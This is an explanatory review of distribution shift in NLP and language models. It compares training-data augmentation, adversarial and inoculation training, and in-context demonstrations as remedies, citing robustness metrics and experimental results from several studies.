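# Training-data augmentation and in-context demonstrations as remedies for distribution shift in language models

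## What is distribution shift, and how is robustness to it measured?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers train or prompt a language model on and the data they later test or use it on. It usually lowers accuracy. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model to sort Amazon product reviews into positive, negative and neutral. It labelled 90.9% of new Amazon reviews correctly but only 49.9% of tweets, even though the task and labels were the same.

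Two common remedies supply the model with more examples. Data augmentation adds altered or generated copies of examples to the training data. Demonstrations are example inputs with their answers that a user places in the prompt. Augmentation is the usual choice for encoder-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text and classify it or mark parts of it. Demonstrations are used with large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can do many tasks from a prompt alone.

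### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

The formal definitions use the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct labels Y. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution (ID) if they have the same P(X, Y) as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the text, stays the same. For example, misspellings change the text of a complaint, but its correct label is still "complaint". P(Y | X) can also change, in which case the same text should get a different label.

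Nobody can write down P(X, Y) for English reviews or exam questions, so in practice researchers classify data by source. Data from the same collection as the training examples count as in-distribution (ID), and data from another collection count as out-of-distribution (OOD). A prompted LLM has no training set for the task, so the demonstrations take its place. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, treat such a model as facing a shift when the demonstrations come from one domain and the test input from another.

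### Kinds of shift

The smallest shifts are perturbations, deliberate edits to an input that usually leave its correct label unchanged. Some edits introduce typos, such as "plcae" for "place", an example from *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Others replace a word with a synonym. People understand the text despite such changes, but altering a few characters can reverse a model's prediction.

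A new domain changes much more of the text. SQuAD is a widely used dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a stretch of the paragraph. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on other material, aiming to change only the source text. More than 100 SQuAD models lost an average of 3.8 points of F1 (a score for word overlap with the correct answer) on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human readers lost at most 3.0 points, which rules out the explanation that the new questions were simply much harder.

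Dialect is another source of shift. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that rewriting questions in African American or Singaporean English lowered LLM accuracy by 5 to 16 points on the reading test BoolQ and by 7 to 20 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These figures cover only questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, which inflates the drops somewhat because an answer that flips by chance can only flip from right to wrong. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports losses from dialect on all three of its benchmarks for email agents, though with dialect features at the highest attested density, a deliberate worst case. Both studies altered existing inputs instead of collecting what speakers actually wrote, so their tests fall between a perturbation and a natural shift, which comes from a new text source.

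Text from a later period can differ in vocabulary and subject, and sometimes in what words mean. A sentiment model trained on old reviews may have learned that "sick" signals a complaint, but in later slang the word can be praise. In that case, P(Y | X) has changed as well as the distribution of inputs.

Some test sets are designed to be hard. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes how people built the NLI test set ANLI by writing hypotheses in repeated rounds with a model in the loop, looking for ones it would get wrong. AdversarialQA applies a similar method to SQuAD passages.

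The last kind of shift breaks a spurious correlation, in which a cue predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Li and colleagues trace one such cue to the people who wrote NLI training examples, who often produced a contradiction by negating the premise. Models therefore learned to answer "contradiction" when a hypothesis contained words such as "no" or "never". Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is a similar cue for entailment. The HANS test set breaks this correlation with pairs that share words but differ in meaning, along the lines of "The senator thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the senator".

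A model that is robust to edited inputs may not be robust to natural shifts. In the best-known study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes such as noise and blur often brought little or no robustness to newly collected photographs. For text, Calderon and colleagues conclude that purpose-built challenge sets overstate how much accuracy models lose under ordinary changes of domain.

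### Where the two remedies enter

To fine-tune an encoder-only model, developers start from a pretrained network that turns each piece of a text into a vector of numbers. They add a small output layer, called a head, which converts those vectors into a probability for each label or, in question answering, into predictions of where the answer starts and ends. Then they repeatedly run labelled examples through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the correct labels, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers augment the data before this training begins. If the texts are reviews, for example, they might add a misspelt copy of each one with its original label. Training on the extra copies affects the weights and takes longer, but the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

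An LLM can do the task without any change to its weights. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains an instruction and the input. In in-context learning (ICL), the user places demonstrations before the input. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), a study of over 350 models, used demonstrations that each consisted of a passage, a question and its answer, and ended the prompt with a new passage and question. The demonstrations make the LLM more likely to continue the text in the same pattern. The user applies this remedy when writing the prompt, and can include a few misspelt demonstrations if they expect misspelt questions. The demonstrations make every prompt longer, and they affect the LLM only while they are in the prompt.

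### Three measures of robustness

OOD accuracy is the share of OOD test items that a model gets right. It is the measure that matters most to someone relying on the model, but it mixes robustness with general skill at the task. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, although it lost 14 points to the shift and the first lost only 5.

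Many studies therefore report the drop, ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. This has a weakness of its own, since the OOD test may just be harder. Calderon and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a model trained on domain A that scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. The drop is 15 points each time. Suppose, though, that a model trained on B's own data would score 80 on B, and one trained on C's own data would score 70 on C. Moving from A to B then costs 5 points against what was attainable. Moving from A to C costs nothing, because C is simply a hard domain. They call the usual figure the source drop, and the shortfall against a model trained on the target domain the target drop. The two are linked:

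source drop = target drop + (ID score on source − ID score on target)

Across more than 14,000 shifts, they found that a harder test domain could often explain a large source drop. The target drop is the fairer measure, but it requires labelled training data from the target domain, and a developer who had those data would probably train on them.

Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, deals with the confusion between robustness and skill directly. It is the OOD accuracy that a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts:

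ER(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID(f))

Here f is the model, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy typical of ordinary fine-tuned models whose ID accuracy is x. To find β, researchers plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a trend. They first pass both accuracies through the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. On these axes the points often fall close to a straight line. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the trend as β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where w is the line's slope, b is its intercept, and expit is the inverse of logit.

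In an invented example of this measure, the trend is logit(OOD) = 0.8 · logit(ID) − 1.0, and a plain model has an ID accuracy of 90.0%. The logit of that accuracy is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.197, so the trend predicts an OOD logit of 0.8 × 2.197 − 1.0 = 0.758, which expit converts to an OOD accuracy of 68.1%. After developers augment the training data, ID accuracy rises to 92.0%, and the same calculation predicts an OOD accuracy of 72.2%.

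| Invented model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | OOD accuracy on the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.0% | 68.1% | 21.9 points | 68.1% | 0 |
| Augmented | 92.0% | 72.2% | 19.8 points | 72.2% | 0 |

Augmentation raised OOD accuracy by 4.1 points and reduced the drop from ID to OOD accuracy by 2.1 points, so it made the model more robust by either measure. Effective robustness is zero both before and after augmentation. On this trend, any other change that raised ID accuracy to 92.0%, such as adding more ordinary training data, would have produced the same OOD gain. If the augmented model had reached 72.2% OOD accuracy with its ID accuracy still at 90.0%, its effective robustness would have been 4.1 points.

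A remedy with zero effective robustness can still be worth having, because users benefit from the 4.1 points. A remedy can also have positive effective robustness but lower accuracy on shifted data. On one test built from video frames, Taori and colleagues found that classifiers hardened against adversarial noise had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Compared with untreated versions of the same network, however, the hardened classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a remedy raise both effective robustness and plain OOD accuracy.

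The measure is only reliable if the fitted trend matches how ID and OOD accuracy are related. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations between the two across many image models and shifts, and weaker ones for some artificial corruptions. In the SQuAD study, each extra point of F1 on the original test went with roughly one extra point on each new test. Yuan and colleagues found that the trend for text varied by task. It was straight for sentiment analysis and bent for question answering. For models trained on the NLI dataset MNLI and tested on ANLI, it was V-shaped, with OOD accuracy at first falling as ID accuracy rose. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Fitting a straight trend to such points will overstate some models'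 robustness.

Good performance on one OOD test also does not imply good performance on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models on NLI data and tested them on seven OOD sets at many points during training. They removed the part of each score that ID accuracy predicted, then checked whether the remainders for different sets were correlated, and found no consistent pattern. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one OOD set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

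### OOD tests that resemble the training data

A test set labeled out-of-distribution (OOD) often differs from the training set only in name. IMDb and SST, which researchers have often used as in-distribution (ID) and OOD data for sentiment analysis, both consist of movie reviews. Yuan and colleagues measured the similarity of the two datasets' average text embeddings at 84.6 on a scale where identical sets score 100, compared with 24.7 for Amazon reviews and tweets. Low similarity doesn't guarantee a hard test either. Amazon and IMDb reviews score just 36.7, but the model trained on Amazon reviews reached 92.7% accuracy on IMDb, higher than its 90.9% on Amazon itself, so a remedy has no lost accuracy to recover there.

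Question answering has the same problem. Awadalla and colleagues counted a new set of Wikipedia questions among their 15 out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, and nearly all models scored about as well on it as on SQuAD, which also comes from Wikipedia. Including such sets makes the average drop in scores smaller.

To correct this, Yuan and colleagues built their benchmark, BOSS, from test sets that differ from the training data and on which accuracy falls steeply. But selecting for a steep fall also selects for difficulty, a problem Calderon and colleagues warn about. BOSS is better suited to comparing remedies than to estimating how much accuracy a typical deployment will lose.

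### What an LLM saw in pretraining

Nobody outside the developer of an LLM can be sure which texts it was pretrained on. Some studies simply assume that their test sets are out of distribution, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) openly does for its two OOD sets. Yuan and colleagues accept only temporal shift as confirmed for LLMs, where the test data appeared after the developer stopped collecting text. Even this confirmation is temporary, because new benchmarks can end up in later training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies spread quickly through repositories and forums, and from there into the next round of training data.

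Training data can be hard to search even when they are public. Boglioni and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model family with public data, and found a direct search of so large a corpus harder than they had expected. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of a later model in the family, Olmo 3. They searched 1% of its pretraining data and all of its later training data for items that restate a test problem in other words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces and for every problem in another, MBPP. Standard filters, which look for matching strings of text, together removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

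The duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded problems from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, a rate they estimate to be natural. Accuracy on held-out MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. They did not test sentiment or NLI data, but many of those test sets have been public for longer, and there is little reason to think that fewer of their items are duplicated in training data.

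Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far a text lies from the pretraining data by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the text's words. For a model whose pretraining data is public, perplexity tracked how often the text's phrases occurred in that data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead tests a small model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories without typos, so any typo in the test is certain to be new to the model. This makes the test clean, but nobody would deploy such a model.

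Unknown training data also undermine effective robustness, because the measure needs an ID test set that matches the model's training data. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on two different collections. When the ID test set came from one collection, the models trained on the other looked more robust. When they swapped the ID test set, the ranking reversed. A model does poorly on an ID test set that does not match its training data, so the trend predicts a low OOD score, which the model then easily beats. The same could happen when researchers compare a prompted LLM with models fine-tuned on SQuAD and use SQuAD as the ID test for both. When Shi and colleagues fit the trend to accuracy on both ID sets at once, most of the apparent advantage of the image models they examined disappeared. For an LLM with undisclosed training data, it is hard to identify a matching ID set.

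## Does training on perturbed examples protect against those perturbations, and against others?

Training on perturbed examples usually makes a model more accurate on the same kind of perturbation, although several studies found errors caused by typos hard to fix this way. It protects much less reliably against other kinds. In the most complete test of transfer between perturbations, fine-tuning on one kind lowered accuracy on the others more often than it raised it.

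### The recipe

Developers start from a labelled training set and work through four steps.

1. They choose the edits. Character edits insert, delete or swap letters, word edits replace or insert words, and sentence edits rephrase the whole text, for example by translating it into another language and back.
2. They check that each label is still correct. Replacing "film" with "movie" does not alter the sentiment of a review, but replacing "5 years" with "10 years" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one. Such an example needs a new label or has to go.
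3. They set λ, the share of edited copies in the training data. At λ = 0 the model trains only on clean text, and at λ = 1 only on edited text.
4. They fine-tune the model on the combined data in the usual way.

Fine-tuning then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

J(θ) = (1 − λ) · E[ℓ(θ; x, y)] + λ · E[ℓ(θ; t(x), y′)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for its loss on one example, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. E is an average over the clean examples (x, y) in the first term, and over both the examples and the random edits t in the second. The label y′ of an edited text is normally the original label y.

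The formula also shows why clean accuracy may fall. Suppose a change to a model's weights would raise its average loss on clean text from 0.20 to 0.30 and lower its average loss on edited text from 0.90 to 0.60. With λ = 0.5, the change lowers the objective from 0.55 to 0.45, so training pushes the weights towards it. With λ = 0.1, the change raises the objective from 0.27 to 0.33, so training pushes against it. In this invented example, the change lowers the objective only when λ is above 0.25.

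### Random edits and worst-case edits

The edits in this objective are random: each copy gets whichever typo the program happens to draw. Adversarial training looks for the edit that hurts the model most. It replaces the average over edits with a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(θ; x′, y) ]

S(x) is the set of permitted variants of x, such as every version with one altered character. Computing the loss for every variant would take too long, so developers estimate it. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, use the gradient g, which gives the direction in which a small change to the text's embedding (the numbers that represent it inside the model) raises the loss fastest. For a small change δ,

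ℓ(e + δ) ≈ ℓ(e) + ⟨g, δ⟩

where e is the embedding and ⟨g, δ⟩ is the inner product. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random δ is almost perpendicular to g, so it barely affects the loss. Setting δ = ε · sign(g) makes every coordinate push the loss upwards. Take an embedding of 768 numbers and suppose that the gradient has the same size a in each. The chosen δ raises the loss by 768εa. If the signs were random, the typical change would be about √768 ≈ 28 times εa, and it would be as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

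A typo can move an embedding much further than small added noise does, because deleting even one letter can make the model split a word into different pieces. Cohen and colleagues therefore list all one-character variants of a text, use the gradient to estimate which would raise the loss most, and train on that one. They fine-tuned the encoder-only model DeBERTa-v3 on 1,000 examples from BLESS, a task of naming the relation between two words. Training on the worst typos raised accuracy from 60.7% to 65.1% on words with a deleted letter, from 56.8% to 62.8% on words with swapped letters, and from 68.5% to 72.5% on words with a doubled letter. Accuracy on clean text stayed near 90%, so a single typo still lowered the trained model's accuracy by 17 to 27 points. Training only on worst-case embedding noise raised accuracy by less than half a point on each type of typo. The comparison has no model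 trained on random typos, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from picking the worst typo and how much from seeing typos at all.

Cohen and colleagues also report much larger gains from fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA on a small subset of Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Adversarial training in the embedding space improved the LoRA model's accuracy by 23.6 points on clean questions and by 17.1 to 18.8 points on questions with replaced, deleted or swapped words. The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy therefore widened by about 5 to 6 points. Because the noise mostly helped the model learn the task from few examples, these gains are weaker evidence of robustness than their size suggests. When they updated all the weights instead, the gains were at most 1.3 points.

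Another family of methods penalises a model when its outputs differ between clean and edited versions of the same input. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty to separate segments of a generated summary, with the most weight on the segment whose meaning changed most. Its results were mixed compared with SMART, an older method that penalises differences across the whole output. With BART-base, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell by an average of 0.1% with the segment penalty and 0.6% with SMART on CNN/DailyMail news articles, but by 1.9% and 1.3% on the news dataset XSum. On biomedical articles with typos, a T5 model lost 32% of its score when trained with the segment penalty and 5% when trained with SMART, though the segment penalty kept the summaries closer in meaning to those the same model produced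 from clean input.

### From distractor sentences to inoculation

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced one of the first well-known challenge sets by ending SQuAD paragraphs with a distractor sentence that resembles the question but does not change the correct answer. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the distractor gives the jersey number of a different quarterback in the fictional "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Models trained on such examples overcame the attack by learning to ignore the last sentence of every paragraph. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2018) reported that typos, whether artificial or natural, also break translation models.

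In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used training on perturbed examples to diagnose why a model fails on them. They took a model trained on the original dataset, fine-tuned it on a small number of challenge examples, and measured its accuracy on the original and challenge test sets. If the model recovers on the challenge set and keeps its original accuracy, the original training data probably lacked variety. If accuracy changes on neither set, the model itself probably cannot handle the perturbation. If accuracy on the original set falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because a cue predicts different labels in each.

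Results varied in one study that used NLI challenge sets made by editing examples from the MNLI dataset. The study tested two models from before BERT, ESIM and a simpler attention model. Some of the edits added a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis, either "and true is true", aimed at models' sensitivity to word overlap between premise and hypothesis, or "and false is not true", which contains a negation. After training on only 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy and remained accurate on the original test.

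Neither model recovered much accuracy on misspellings, however, and a version of ESIM that also read each word letter by letter did no better. The way the model represented individual words therefore does not fully explain the failure.

Questions about numbers produced the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic from, and lost much of its original accuracy. Liu, Schwartz and Smith traced this to patterns in the data. "More than" or "less than" appeared in 35% of the hypotheses, and 95% of these were labelled "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the set. On the distractor sentences, 400 examples let the question-answering model BiDAF recover more than 60% of its loss, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. A model can thus do well on perturbed examples after training by learning patterns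 left by the way researchers produced them.

Later researchers used inoculation as a remedy and applied it to pretrained models, but it often still lowered performance on the original data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited examples of inference from tables. Accuracy rose on the difficult edited examples and fell on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) returned to question answering because the 2019 method had lowered performance there. This later work did not settle whether training on one kind of edit protects against another.

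### Transfer between edits in table-based inference

In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on perturbed examples protects against those perturbations and others, using a method called multi-set inoculation. Their task is a form of natural language inference in which the premise is a table of facts, such as the information box for a comic series, and the hypothesis is a sentence about it. They edited only the hypothesis, in five ways: misspelling words, adding or removing a negation, changing a number, changing a location, and paraphrasing.

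Misspelling and paraphrasing don't change the label, but the other three perturbations often do. For instance, the table supports the statement that the series "is" long-term, so it contradicts the statement that it "isn't". A model can fail on such an example by keeping its original prediction after the edit, whereas it fails on a typo by changing a prediction that should have stayed the same.

They first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the original training data. Then they made five more versions of it, each fine-tuned on 500 examples of one edit, and tested every version on all five edits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

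| Further fine-tuning on | Original test | Misspelling | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Misspelling | 75.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Number | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Location | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 |
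| Paraphrase | 73.6 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 |

Training a model on one type of edit raised its accuracy on that edit by 12.1 points on average. Nearly all of this gain came from the three edits that can change the label. Training on negation raised accuracy on negation by 25.0 points, while training on misspellings raised accuracy on misspellings by 1.9 points and training on paraphrases lowered accuracy on paraphrases by 0.3 points. Each test set had at most 1,000 items, so differences of a point or two mean little.

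When models were tested on edits they had not trained on, accuracy fell in 12 of the 20 combinations, and the average change across all 20 was a loss of 1.2 points. The largest gains, 12.8 and 17.4 points, came when models trained on number edits were tested on location edits and vice versa. Without that pair, the average loss was 3.0 points. The two edits are similar, since both replace one fact in the sentence with another that the table may not support. Training on many such sentences may also have made the models too ready to answer "contradiction". That would explain why the model trained on location edits, which was the most accurate on those edits, fell from 72.7% to 55.8% accuracy on the original test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith had warned that inoculation with unbalanced labels can teach a model little more than the most common answer.

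Gupta and colleagues compared ways of training one model to handle all five edits. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on the edits one after another, using 500 examples of each. The result depended heavily on the order, because the model lost much of what it had learned earlier. When numbers came last, the model scored 85.4% on numbers and 48.8% on misspellings. When numbers came first and misspellings last, it scored 58.9% on misspellings but 56.1% on numbers, which was 11 points lower than before any of this training. Over four orders, the average change in score across the five edits ranged from −1.9 to +4.4 points.

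Training on a mixture of the edits worked better. With 500 examples of each edit, the average gain was 8.5 points, and accuracy on the original test was almost unchanged at 72.6%. Even with 100 examples of each, the average gain was 5.8 points. Including more examples of the edits on which the starting model was weakest gave slightly larger gains than an equal mixture when the training set had 1,000 or 1,500 examples in total, but slightly smaller gains when it had 500.

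Training on the mixture raised accuracy by 19.2 points on negation, 14.8 on numbers and 10.3 on locations, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points on misspellings and 1.5 on paraphrases. Including misspelt and paraphrased examples still helped. When Gupta and colleagues left them out and trained on the other three types, accuracy dropped to 58.0% on the original examples, 47.8% on misspellings and 53.9% on paraphrases. The misspelt and paraphrased examples seem to have helped mainly by keeping the model trained on the original task, since these edits don't change what the hypotheses mean.

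Gupta and colleagues also tested the mixture-trained models on an edit absent from training, which swaps the positions of words, changing "born inside of the U.S." to "inside born of the U.S." Accuracy was 74.6% with 500 training examples per edit and 73.4% with 100, compared with 79% for the starting model, which had not been trained on any edits. They present this as evidence of robustness to unseen edits, but the results show no gain over the starting model. The drop may be due to chance, since the set has only about 100 items.

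### Perturbed demonstrations for prompted models

Gupta and colleagues did the same experiment in a prompt, giving GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, six demonstrations with written reasoning. In some prompts, all six were unedited. In others, three were unedited and three showed one kind of edit, with a short explanation of it. The table gives accuracy on 300 edited hypotheses of each kind.

| Prompt for GPT-3.5 | Misspelling | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase | Average |
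|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.0 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 57.6 |
| Unedited demonstrations | 63.0 | 69.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| With misspellings | 67.6 | 65.3 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| With negations | 60.3 | 64.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 61.2 |
| With changed numbers | 62.3 | 66.3 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 62.9 |
| With changed locations | 62.6 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
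| With paraphrases | 59.0 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 67.3 | 63.2 |

Every kind of demonstration beat the instruction alone on average, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that explaining one perturbation prepares an LLM for others. Unedited demonstrations are a fairer comparison, and only the prompt that demonstrated misspellings did better than those. Its lead of 2.9 points is modest for test sets of this size. The prompts also did not help most on the edits they demonstrated. On negations, the prompt that demonstrated negations scored 64.6%, while the one with unedited demonstrations scored 69.6%. The open model LLaMA-2-70b showed the same pattern, averaging 62.7% on edited hypotheses with unedited demonstrations and 60.7% when each prompt demonstrated the edit being tested.

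Prompts that combined all five edits improved accuracy over the bare instruction for GPT-3.5 and the smaller LLaMA-2-13b. More demonstrations with short descriptions worked better than fewer with long descriptions. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned three LLMs on 300 examples, 50 for each edit and 50 unedited. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B improved, but Flan-T5-large, which had already been trained on NLI tasks, did not.

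### Code models and the value of ordinary fine-tuning

Instructions given to code-generating models can also contain typos and rewording. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested six base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, two of which were CodeLlama-7B loaded at different numerical precisions. To compare types of edit, they fine-tuned each model 14 times, once on clean data and 13 times on edited data. Nine of the edited datasets used a single type of edit, such as random typos, inserted synonyms or a change to the past tense. Three combined the edits at one level (character, word or sentence), and one combined all the edits. The training set had about 30,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and they edited only the instructions.

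Their main measure is pass@1, the share of programming problems for which the model's first program passes all the tests. They also report relative degradation, the proportion of its pass@1 that a model loses when the problem descriptions contain edits. The six models' averages on 161 Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark were as follows.

| Training | Pass@1, clean descriptions | Pass@1, edited descriptions | Relative degradation |
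|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on edited data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Training on edited data raised scores on edited descriptions by 20.6 points over the base models, but ordinary fine-tuning on clean data raised them by 20.1. Using edited data instead of clean data therefore added half a point on edited descriptions, and it lowered scores on clean ones by one point. The effect varied by model. On edited descriptions, one CodeLlama version rose from 25.4% with clean training to 29.3% with edited training, while DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

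Liu, Foundjem and colleagues measured how consistently training on each type of edit reduced relative degradation more than clean fine-tuning did, on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means an improvement in every pair. Character edits scored 0.64 and word edits 0.57. Sentence edits scored 0.16, which is not statistically significant. A mixture of all three scored 0.65, barely more than character edits alone.

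These comparisons provide little evidence about transfer, because in the main experiments, models trained on a single edit were tested only on clean descriptions and on edits of the same level. The only published results across levels are for StarCoderBase-1B, the smallest model. Each figure is pass@1 in percent.

| StarCoderBase-1B fine-tuned on | Clean | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
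|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character edits | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence edits | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three levels | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on one level of edit lowered pass@1 on the other levels in four of six cases, compared with fine-tuning on clean examples. Training on a mixture of levels did at least as well as clean fine-tuning on all three levels, but its only clear gain was 2.3 points on character edits. The benchmark is so small that one point represents fewer than two problems.

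The word-edit row also shows a small drop alongside low accuracy. The model trained on word edits lost only 3.5% of its pass@1 when the descriptions had word edits, while the model trained on clean data lost 13.6%. But the model trained on word edits still solved fewer of the word-edited problems than the clean-trained model, because its accuracy on the clean versions had fallen too.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues also varied λ, the share of edited data in the training set, from 0% to 100%. They recommend 50% to 70%. Below 30%, the models gained little robustness, and from 90% upwards, overall accuracy fell, although clean pass@1 never dropped by more than 5 points. Doubling the amount of training data at a 60% share reduced degradation further in four of the six models, but tripling it mostly brought no further improvement.

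### Training on several prompt templates

An LLM that classifies text receives each input inside a template, a fixed instruction with slots for the text and the possible labels. Rewording the template therefore perturbs every input. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025) studies this kind of perturbation on a task where the model reads values from a table column, such as "London, Boston, Seattle", and chooses a label, such as "Location".

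They fine-tuned models on prompts from either one template or three. The three templates ordered the instruction, values and label list differently, and each drew its values from the column in a different way. They then tested both kinds of model on the template common to both training sets and on two new ones, a plain paraphrase and a rambling, informal version full of asides.

In this case, the protection carried over. FLAN-T5 Base, trained on one template with 0.5% of the training columns from VizNet, a collection of web tables, had an F1 score (a measure of label accuracy) of 47.0 on that template, 41.0 on the paraphrase and 20.0 on the rambling version. When trained on three templates, it scored 51.9, 51.7 and 51.2. Larger models were already less sensitive to the choice of template and gained less. For FLAN-UL2, trained on 2% of the columns from a second collection, SOTAB, using three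 templates instead of one raised the score on the rambling template from 70.4 to 73.5.

Using three templates also triples the number of training prompts, so Meng and colleagues ran a second comparison with equal numbers of prompts. One set of models was trained on every SOTAB training column in one template, and the other on a third of the columns in three templates. The single-template models were best on the template they were trained on, but their scores varied more across templates. For FLAN-UL2, the spread was nearly 4 points with one template and 2.3 with three.

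The effect was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meng and colleagues fine-tuned by updating all the weights. After training on one template, its F1 averaged 58 points lower on the two new templates, a paraphrase and a rambling version, than on the familiar one. Training on three templates closed much of this gap, raising F1 on the paraphrase to about the level of the familiar template and F1 on the rambling version by 33 points.

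These results probably differ from the table-inference results because the edits change different things. A new template contains the same question about the same column and varies just the wording and order of the parts, which a model can already learn to ignore from the three training templates. In table inference, learning to notice a changed number gives a model no practice in reading misspelt words.

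### Repairing the text first

A developer can have a model correct errors in its instructions before it does a task, instead of training it to tolerate them. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach, called self-denoising, on instructions for judging grammar, answering an inference question and classifying sentiment. The model is first given the damaged instruction, a few examples of repairs and a request to restore the instruction. It then follows the restored instruction to do the task. In an iterative version, the model repeats the repair until the instruction stops changing, up to a maximum of five times.

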